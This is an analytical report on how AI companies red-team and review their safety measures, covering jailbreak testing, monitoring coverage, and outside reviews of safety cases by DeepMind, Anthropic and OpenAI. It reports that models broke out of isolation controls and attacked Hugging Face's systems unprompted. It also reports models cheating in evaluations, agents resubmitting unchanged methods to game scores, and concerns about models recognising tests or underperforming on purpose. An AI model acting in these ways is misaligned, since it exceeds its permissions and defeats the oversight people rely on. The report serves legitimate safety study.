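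An outside review of the report is required only if the report both covers a model that can replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and leaves out of its public version information that matters for judging the risk. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve them.

These are good protections against a reviewer who wants to please the client. But the reviewers assess Anthropic's own report rather than search its safeguards for flaws, and they can't block a release. They receive the report up to a week after the board and the trust do and have 30 days to comment, so Anthropic may have decided before they finish. The company hopes reviews will finish earlier in future.

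### Why the companies avoid fixed rules

An early version of Anthropic's policy set the effort for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities at 1% of computing power. In 2024 the company replaced this figure with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from real adversaries, explaining that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. It also relaxed a three-month testing schedule, because the schedule had led teams to test often when they could have been improving their tests.

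These rules were about measuring what a model can do, but the same trade-off applies to testing safeguards. Matching real attackers is a better aim than using a fixed share of computing power, since attackers' efforts don't depend on that share. But it is also much harder to check, and a team that wants to finish can persuade itself that the attackers will be weak.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework's sections on safeguards don't commit OpenAI to much, because they don't specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work.

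Anthropic has a goal that could help to fill this gap. It wants its own testers to become better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined, which presumably they aren't yet. Tracking progress towards this goal would also give a rough measure of detection probability. If bounty hunters reported 20 jailbreaks and Anthropic's staff had already found five of them, the staff would have caught about 25% of the flaws that these outsiders could find.

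### How hard did OpenAI search?

Companies report their testing in system cards, which they publish when they release a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the first model the company judged to have reached its "Critical" level of hacking ability. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

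One part of OpenAI's automated search for ways round Astra's safeguards took the equivalent of about 200,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or about eight days on 1,000 chips. For an earlier model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* card reported more than 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 29 days on 1,000 chips.

The Astra figure doesn't show that OpenAI searched less hard the second time, because it covers only one part of the search, leaves out the computing power that the attacking programs used, and comes from a period when those programs had become more efficient. The comparison mostly shows that GPU-hours are a poor measure of search effort. OpenAI described its GPT-5.6 testing as more intensive than for any earlier release, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that the testing was enough.

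OpenAI's internal attackers could also often read the rules Astra's safeguards follow and Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. An ordinary attacker can see neither, so an hour of internal searching should be worth more than an hour of searching from outside.

Previously reported jailbreaks and systematic variations on known methods did not produce successful attacks on a benchmark of hacking tasks. But when OpenAI searched for new methods, it found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. The company added protections against these and kept testing them.

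OpenAI doesn't report how many new jailbreaks it found, how long each one took to find, or when it found the last one. Those figures would help readers judge whether new flaws were becoming rare or still appearing at a steady rate.

It would be especially useful to know how long each universal jailbreak took to find, because OpenAI doesn't claim that Astra has none. It thinks that some probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and expensive to discover. Astra would meet that standard if finding one took a year of work, but not if it took an afternoon.

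OpenAI followed some of the advice that researchers give to people who design defences. It tested Astra against attackers that adapt to the model's answers, including some that OpenAI had not used in training, and measured how the model's performance changed as attackers made more attempts. It also ran a static test with prompts that attacking programs had written to beat earlier models. Without its other safeguards, Astra refused 97.3% of the prompts about high-risk biology, compared with 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of that gap arose because the prompts were aimed at older models.

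Six days after the release, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of its alignment tests. The card now warns that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

### Why did the testing end?

In *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release but described a new wave of attacks on the model as still under way. It released Astra two days later and continued testing afterwards, so in one sense it had not decided that it had tested enough.

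Releasing a model while tests are still running may be reasonable, since a company that always has another round in progress would otherwise never release anything. But it makes the choice of when to let the public use the model the decision that matters. OpenAI explains what it tested and why it considers the safeguards strong, but not what result from the unfinished tests would have changed its decision. If it had written that down beforehand, outsiders could tell whether the last round of testing could have affected the release.

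OpenAI sometimes says in advance when it can skip a test, or at least gives a clear reason afterwards. It did not test GPT-6 Luna, a smaller model, for the most dangerous biological abilities because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test at the next level down. That seems a sensible way to save effort, provided results on the easier tests predict results on the harder ones well.

### What outside testers found

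Four private firms also tried to jailbreak Astra before its release. OpenAI told them which layer of its safeguards had blocked each attack, information that ordinary users would not get. None of the firms found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one.

An attack counted only if it got the model to do things OpenAI's policies forbid and left it able to do them well. This is reasonable, because an attack that ruins the model's abilities is less useful to a criminal, but it means the firms may have found weaknesses that didn't count. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were or how many hours they spent.

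Four firms is a small sample. If each had a 53% chance of finding a qualifying jailbreak and they searched independently, all four would still fail about 5% of the time. Treating each firm as a single trial understates the evidence, because a firm may make thousands of attempts. But the firms have worked with OpenAI over several launches, which may have given them its habits as well as knowledge of its systems. They also have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company, though there is no evidence that this influenced what they reported.

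Anthropic had a similarly clean result from outside testers before members of the public beat an updated version of its filter within a week.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, got a less favorable result for Astra than OpenAI did in its own tests. SecureBio sent the model requests that it thought a safe model should refuse, and Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of them. When OpenAI tested the model on its own, Astra answered safely 99.8% of the time on severe biological risks and 97.0% on "dual-use" requests, which could serve good or harmful purposes.

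The two sets of tests used different questions, so the gap doesn't prove that OpenAI missed anything. SecureBio decided which of its requests should be refused, and OpenAI might have chosen to allow some of them. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66.2% of requests, but SecureBio had noted that its answers to the rest varied in how risky they were. SecureBio's result is still useful because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's view of what counts as a flaw.

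Sometimes a flaw causes a failure before any tester finds it. In 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of some models with their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* recounts that the models got past controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's research systems. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had told them to attack it.

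OpenAI believes, perhaps correctly, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. But the isolation controls were also a safety scheme, and OpenAI was relying on them because it had reduced the other safeguards. The company has documented that these controls failed, but we can only infer whether it had tested them too little or had tested them hard and been unlucky. It has since begun testing the boundaries of these isolated environments automatically and continuously.

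In November OpenAI announced a closer kind of outside review. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) will examine its models, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. Like the Space Shuttle review, the arrangement has rules for settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results.

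### Does competition cut testing short?

In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it might "adjust" its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) linked this policy to growing pressure to release models quickly. OpenAI replied that it would not adjust the requirements lightly and would keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

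The same month, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that OpenAI had given some testers only days to check its latest models, while earlier testers had months. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. If that is right, a one-week test with the same methods would have missed them.

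OpenAI disputed that it was compromising on safety and said automated tests had made its checks more efficient. Both sides could be right about the facts, because automation lets a company run many more tests in a week but helps less with dangers that somebody has to think of before they can be tested for. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and people who are unhappy with a company may be more willing to talk to reporters.

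Anthropic has changed its commitments too. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the company originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time. The 2026 policy makes firm promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its rivals or when all its main rivals have strong protections.

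Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace of development and the world may end up less safe. It says this situation has not yet arisen. The argument could well be correct, but it is convenient for a company that wants to release a model, and it can be used against almost any delay. Anthropic was therefore wise to require the board and the trust to approve decisions that depend on it.

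There is also good evidence that competition does not always keep companies from slowing down. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI would slow Astra's development and test it further, because OpenAI could not rule out from early results that the model had reached the Critical level. OpenAI had already paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that it also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August.

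These precautions take time and money. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% to the computing power it needed. This suggests that OpenAI does not always choose the cheapest option.

A rule that OpenAI had written in advance seems to have made a difference. Its framework requires stronger safeguards for a model at the Critical level, even during development, so a worrying result triggered a delay. But the rule doesn't specify how much testing those safeguards need before the company can rely on them. Astra came out 27 days after the Axios report, and without a stated standard for the safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether that was enough time. The recent incident may also have made OpenAI more cautious than usual, since another failure so soon would have been very embarrassing.

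### Which causes of early stopping are documented?

The best-documented risk is that companies don't bear all the harm from a missed flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that the protection they provide can depend on what their rivals do. Anthropic also admits that safety work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". These documents show that the companies have a motive to stop early. But apart from the anonymous accounts of shortened testing, the claim that it ended any particular search too soon is an inference.

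There is less direct evidence that companies overestimate how well their searches find faults. The Hugging Face incident shows that one set of controls was weaker than OpenAI needed it to be. Members of the public got past Anthropic's filter, but the company had kept testing after its first clean result, so this is not a second example. Outsiders can't check for overconfidence more generally, because companies rarely publish how often their tests catch a known fault.

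Motivated stopping is the hardest to establish. It would help to know how long each company kept testing after good results and how long after bad ones, but none of the three publishes this. Their structure allows motivated stopping, since the same organisation runs the search, decides which findings are serious and benefits from the release. OpenAI's delay of Astra suggests that bad results can still affect release decisions, but it doesn't show whether the good results that followed were scrutinised as closely.

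### What the law requires

The companies' voluntary frameworks became a model for several laws, as GovAI notes. Those laws mostly require developers to publish how they manage risk, and let them decide how much to test. The table draws on the texts of the European rules and on two summaries of the American laws, The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

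| Law or code | In effect from | Main duties for large developers | Minimum amount of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report serious incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | None |
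| EU code of practice | August 2025 | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, usually with independent outside evaluators | No fixed amount, but evaluators need adequate resources |

California's law goes a little further than disclosure, because a company must follow the framework it publishes. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep stopping rules out of the framework. A company that promised 1,000 hours of outside testing might break the law if it stopped at 900, but it could stop whenever it liked if it had promised only "rigorous testing".

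The penalties are also small relative to the companies' revenue. New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue for any of them. Reputational damage and private lawsuits may well matter more.

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits, and their value will depend on what auditors examine. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, but it covers whether the company followed its own procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. A company could pass such a review even if its testers had searched poorly for flaws, as long as the right people had signed off. Audits would be more useful if auditors could also plant known flaws and see how many the company's testers found.

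European rules come closest to governing how companies search for flaws. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to do adversarial testing, which means deliberately attacking the model. The code of practice is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. It calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or the company has tried and failed to find anyone qualified. It sets no minimum number of hours for the evaluators and no target for their chance of finding a flaw.

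OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's published framework under California's SB 53 and its public summary under the European code. Using one document saves effort, but it also means that regulators in California and Europe start from the same company-written account.

The developers themselves have asked for more outside judgement. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. OpenAI wants governments to build up public bodies that can evaluate models before release. If the outside body had the power to demand more testing, either change could mean that developers no longer decide alone when to stop.

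## What have outsiders found in AI companies' own safety arguments?

A company can explain why it thinks a model is safe enough by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The argument has one main claim, for example that releasing the model would not create an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. The writers split this into smaller claims, such as that the model would not make familiar kinds of attack easier and that it could not enable new kinds. They keep splitting claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as test results.

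A defeater is a reason to doubt one of the steps. In the cyberattack example, the testers may not have given the model the tools a real attacker would use. The company can answer a defeater with better evidence, fix the problem, or accept the remaining risk and explain why. The company that wrote the case usually also decides when to stop looking for defeaters.

Small doubts add up quickly. If a conclusion depends on n independent steps that must all be right, and each has the same chance of being right, then:

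confidence in the conclusion = (confidence in each step)ⁿ

Barrett and colleagues studied a fragment of a safety case with seven parts. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each part. If a developer was 99.3% confident in each part but should have been 97% confident, its confidence in the conclusion should be only 81%. An argument can support higher confidence if several separate lines of evidence support the same claim.

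Employees who write a safety case for their own company's model will tend to look for evidence that fits its conclusion, as Wason's students did with their number rules. They may also want the company to release the model. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has suggested that reviewers try to show that the system is unsafe. These reviewers would still be biased, but in the opposite direction from the author.

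### A review of Google DeepMind's argument

In 2025 researchers at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. They argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and what situation it is in) and stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans. They tested the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model and concluded from its poor results that it could not cause severe harm this way.

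In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) followed Leveson's advice and tried to show that DeepMind's argument was not good enough. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work in total.

The reviewers first read the case separately and noted their concerns, so that one person's first idea would not influence the others. They worked out how a model used inside Google might cause severe harm, and checked whether it would need both abilities to do so. Two of them went through the argument step by step, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. The team also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the original case could not justify deploying the model.

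One of DeepMind's central premises was that people working under a company's ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. DeepMind inferred that an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the best human saboteurs to cause such harm. The reviewers found two counterexamples, neither of which required anyone to hide anything. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone.

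The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one, because Knight Capital's loss would not meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm (more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties). Both disasters were also accidents. A company that makes thousands of changes may let through one that happens to be disastrous, whereas a scheming AI would have to find a harmful change that its overseers would accept. The examples undermine the premise as DeepMind worded it, but they don't show how much stealth a scheming model would need.

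The reviewers also asked how strongly the test results supported the argument. Just as finding no flaws means little if the search would often miss them, a model's poor test results mean little if a dangerous model would often have scored poorly too. A dangerous model might do so because the tests are unlike real work or because it underperforms on purpose.

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was bad at the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm in real use. They expressed these judgments in words because they thought numerical estimates would be too subjective.

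Some other gaps were simpler. DeepMind did not define severe harm in the case, or explain whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. It also didn't say what would make the case out of date, although AI companies are trying to improve some of the abilities that the case required the model to lack.

DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the argument and the tests, which made this criticism possible. It also listed several defeaters, though it did not estimate how much risk they left. The reviewers found the case more open about its structure and weak points than most public justifications for releasing a model. They held it to the standard for a real deployment decision, though they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to decide anything or had meant it only as research. An exploratory paper can reasonably leave out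 details that such a decision would need. DeepMind may also have had relevant documents that it didn't publish, and the reviewers had little contact with the company.

The reviewers used their preferred method for writing safety cases as the standard, and one of them, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop it. Several of the faults they listed were departures from that method, which don't necessarily make a conclusion less likely to be true. The CrowdStrike example and the doubts about the tests matter more because they would be problems under any method.

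### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has had a much closer look at Anthropic's arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic showed METR unredacted drafts and internal documents, answered its questions, and published METR's review alongside an internal one.

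The table compares METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) with two of its later reviews, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR called an issue significant if it cast real doubt on a claim without affecting the main conclusion.

| Review | Anthropic's conclusion | METR's view of it | Significant issues before and after revisions |
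|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Very low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed | 6, then 3 |
| March 2026 | Very low but not negligible risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak | 8, then 6 |
| May 2026 | Very low risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research | Agreed, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate | 5, then 4 |

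The last figure for May assumes a correction that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR also had a category for critical issues, meaning issues that would probably change the conclusion, but never used it.

METR's clearest success came from asking Anthropic in 2025 to confirm a list of assumptions, including that training had not penalised the model for expressing bad intentions in its chain of thought. A model penalised for this may learn to stop writing such thoughts down while still having them. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

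Without METR's question, Anthropic would probably have published an argument that relied on a mistaken belief about its own training. The company already had the information it needed to find the mistake. This is good evidence that it stopped checking too early, but not that it wanted a particular answer.

A problem that METR found in 2026 looks more like motivated reasoning. Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could soon replace an entry-level researcher, and its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. At first, three said this was likely within three months and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five, counted them all as negative, and reported that none of the 16 thought the model could soon do this. METR later learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

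The five respondents who gave worrying answers may well have misread the question, and METR saw nothing in Anthropic's summaries to suggest that the company had put strong pressure on them. But some of the other 11 may have misread it too, and because Anthropic followed up only on the worrying answers, any mistakenly reassuring ones would have gone uncorrected. The answer options were also too coarse for the survey's purpose. The lowest was a chance below 50%, so even if all 16 respondents had chosen it, the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

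METR's main objection to the sabotage reports remained after the revisions. In both 2025 and 2026, it warned that Anthropic's alignment tests might be misleading because the model could tell that they were tests. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed. While measuring the models' abilities, it caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 runs and the previous model in five, though it checked the two models differently. It suspected that more misbehaviour had gone undetected.

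METR also recommended that Anthropic monitor far more of its use of Claude Code, a programming tool, than the 10% it was covering. If monitoring covers a random 10% of sessions, a model would have to misbehave in about 22 sessions before there was a 90% chance that at least one of those had been monitored.

METR has since worked with more companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents they use internally. In October 2026 METR also reported weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents.

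### How much can these reviews prove?

The review of DeepMind and the three reviews of Anthropic are too few to show how often companies' safety arguments are unsound, and two of the four mainly concern the same model. The sample also isn't random, because the companies had published their arguments or invited the reviewers, and a company with something to hide would probably do neither.

People looking for faults will find some in almost any long argument, so the number they find is weak evidence of the argument's quality. Whether a fault would change a decision matters more. METR never found a fault that would have changed its view of the overall risk, even when it thought Anthropic had failed to show that the risk was low.

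METR agreed with Anthropic partly because of Opus 4.6's record after release. In March 2026, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without major incidents. In May it again relied on that record, along with its own tests, and it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had only the company's evidence. A company doesn't have such a record when it decides whether to release a model, so METR's reviews support the conclusion that Opus 4.6 was low-risk, but they don't show that Anthropic had good enough evidence for this at the time.

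Even a careful reviewer can miss a fact that nobody mentions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's August 2026 disclosure that filters meant to stop its models from helping to make biological weapons had not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges.

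METR was reviewing another part of Anthropic's February risk report during some of that time, and did not examine the sections on biological weapons. A reviewer who did examine them could have missed the gap by checking only whether the argument made sense. Finding the gap would have required checking whether the filters were running everywhere they should.

Planted errors could test these reviewers too. If the reviewers criticized sound safety cases as harshly as flawed ones, their criticism would be of little use in deciding which models to release.

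### What a reviewer needs

Outsiders can look for weak reasoning in a published safety argument, but they need access to the company to check the facts behind it. The outside reviewers of DeepMind's argument had to infer what the company meant by severe harm. METR could ask Anthropic questions and arrange private interviews with employees to check the answers. But it had interviewed only one employee by the time it finished its first review, and it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power the company had used to train its newer models.

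Reviewers also need to be free to publish. Anthropic had the right to veto both of METR's 2026 reviews but did not use it. It also let METR say publicly that the reviews were under way, so people would probably have noticed if one had never appeared. METR wants future arrangements to let a company remove sensitive details but not block a review.

Time also constrains outside review. Four months of one person's work would take six people working full-time about three weeks. METR needed about three weeks to prepare its March review and about seven for the one it published in May. In both cases the model was already in public use. A company that wants outside criticism to affect a release has to invite reviewers earlier or wait for them to finish.

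A company can also limit a review by choosing what the reviewers see. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and another research group, Redwood Research. He alleged that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the investigation and given the investigators data on only one week of the incident. If so, they might have missed something worse in another week.

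Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the company's August 2026 report but had not done so. According to The Next Web, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low in the August report.

Reviewers also depend on employees willing to talk to them. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation, and Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases.

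According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

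In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that they followed the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to the press. They worry that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI has repeatedly denied their allegations and says it has not abandoned its commitment to safety.

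The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI did not explain in its announcement what information the three had mishandled. It may have had good reasons, but outsiders can't check its account. Companies are entitled to protect their secrets, and they would probably share less with reviewers if they couldn't trust their own staff. But even if the dismissals were justified, employees who don't know which conversations with a reviewer could get them fired are likely to say less. The three ask in their letter for well-defined internal procedures for this kind of work. A written rule about what staff may tell a reviewer would be a good start and would make real breaches easier to prove.

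## Can AI models search for the flaws instead?

AI models now write much of the code at leading AI companies and review a growing share of it, so companies could also use them to look for flaws in safety schemes. Unlike a human tester, a model won't stop out of boredom after thousands of harmless outputs, or because its bonus depends on a release. But if a company asks a model to check code that the same model wrote, the author is still testing its own work.

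### Do models notice their own mistakes?

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested language models on the same errors in their own answers and in text from outside. The average blind spot was 64.5%, meaning that for every 100 errors the models could correct in outside text, they missed roughly 64 when the errors were in their own answers. A further test used mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected. The models knew enough to catch these mistakes, but did so only when the mistakes appeared to be someone else's.

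The models seem to have lacked the habit of correcting themselves more than the ability. On one set of maths problems, they used words that signal a correction 179.5% more often after errors from outside sources than after their own. Making a model continue with a word such as "But" or "However" helped it correct itself.

These results may not apply to the strongest models of 2026. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) notes that the 64.5% came from 14 open-source models that, unlike today's leading models, don't reason before they answer. It suggests having a model review its work in a new session, so that the work looks like outside text. This is easy to do and sounds sensible, but the paper didn't measure the blind spot directly. A new session also can't help with an error that the model wouldn't recognise in anyone's work.

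Outside feedback is a more dependable remedy. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) reviewed earlier research and found that self-correction works on tasks where reliable external feedback is available. For example, if a model's answer is that a filter blocks an attack, a program can run the attack and report the result.

### Do models prefer their own work?

Models that grade answers often favour their own. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found this bias even when the judge had a list of specific criteria. On a measure where 1 means no bias, judges scored 1.88 on programming answers they recognised as their own. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that simply labelling text as the judge's own or another's can bias the verdict.

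Using a different model from the same family may not solve the problem. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found that all the image-reading models it tested favoured their own answers to some extent. Among models based on Qwen, a Chinese model family, judges also favoured another family member's answers in nine of the twelve pairings.

Other evidence suggests that the bias is smaller than it looks, or isn't about authorship. A model might rate its own answers highly because they are good. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examined data from an earlier study in which models had favoured model-written text, and detected no extra preference for the models' own writing.

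The most relevant test of recent models is *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026). Five frontier models, including Claude Opus 5.5, proposed ideas for improving small machine learning systems and predicted how much each idea would help. The researchers compared each model's optimism about its own ideas with the other four models' optimism about the same ideas. The difference was negligible, at 0.01 standard deviations (uncertainty range −0.06 to +0.08).

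This is good news about motivated stopping, at least for predictions that an experiment can check. It is less reassuring about shared blind spots, because all the models underestimated how large the biggest changes would be. Asking a second model would not have corrected that error, and there was no motivated bias for it to remove.

### Tests that agree with the bug

Like human developers, a model that writes tests for a program can make the mistake of taking the expected answer from the program's own code. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) tested whether a model could judge statements about a program's correct output. The model rejected more of the correct statements when the code had a bug. In one case it judged that a function should return −2 because the faulty code returned −2.

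*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) describes models that still treat a bug as intended behaviour and write tests that confirm it. One remedy is to have the model write a short description of what the code is for, then use it when writing the tests. This can work even if the model has only the faulty code to describe, presumably because a summary of the code's purpose leaves out the faulty detail.

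A good coverage score can hide the problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that higher coverage went with better bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but coverage wasn't a reliable guide when they wrote tests from faulty code. A developer looking for bugs is working with faulty code but doesn't know which parts are faulty.

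AI-written tests can still detect more bugs than the tests people have already written. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), models given relevant material from each project wrote tests that detected 69% of 29 real bugs in Python programs, while the existing human tests detected 17.2%. This comparison probably overstates the models' advantage. The human tests were general-purpose, and any bug they had caught early would have been less likely to end up in a collection of real bugs. The models' tests were also meant for use when somebody fixes a bug, which is easier than searching with no idea where the bug might be.

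### When the search has a score

AI agents do research very well when they can measure their progress. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of AI agents ten known faults to reduce in small open models. The faults included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. They read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about 30 minutes on one chip, saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

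The agents' best methods reduced all ten faults. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety also proposed ideas, with up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The people couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them, while the agents' winning method was the best of about 150. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. But the agents' ability to try that many methods is still an advantage, and the model costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher.

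The agents produced many ideas, but most were similar. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on a well-known paper. On power seeking, 95% used the same type of training. This lack of variety did not obviously lower the scores. When the researchers accepted only unusual ideas, the winning method did much better in a separate audit for power seeking but worse for sycophancy.

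Some agents also exploited the scoring. Monitoring caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One agent called this "a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A person who repeats a noisy safety test until it passes is doing the same thing. None of the methods Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

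### When nobody has the answer

Chen and colleagues' agents could succeed because people had already decided which ten faults mattered and built tests for them. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls problems like this "number-go-up" tasks, a phrase from Carlsmith. Anyone can check the result, so it is fairly safe to give such a task even to an untrusted AI. People still have to choose which numbers are worth improving and judge whether a safety technique will keep working on more capable models.

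When an AI model searches for flaws, some of its findings are easy to check and others are not. Anyone can run a jailbreak to see whether it works, but deciding whether a safety case has overlooked a threat takes judgement. A perfect score on known faults is no evidence about faults that nobody has thought to test.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models make open-ended judgements of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about. Models had to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

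The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, but scored 48% when it did less reasoning. The others did about as well as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. Scores from researchers outside the original discussion matched the preferred answer an estimated 77% of the time.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with safety research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions warning against this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

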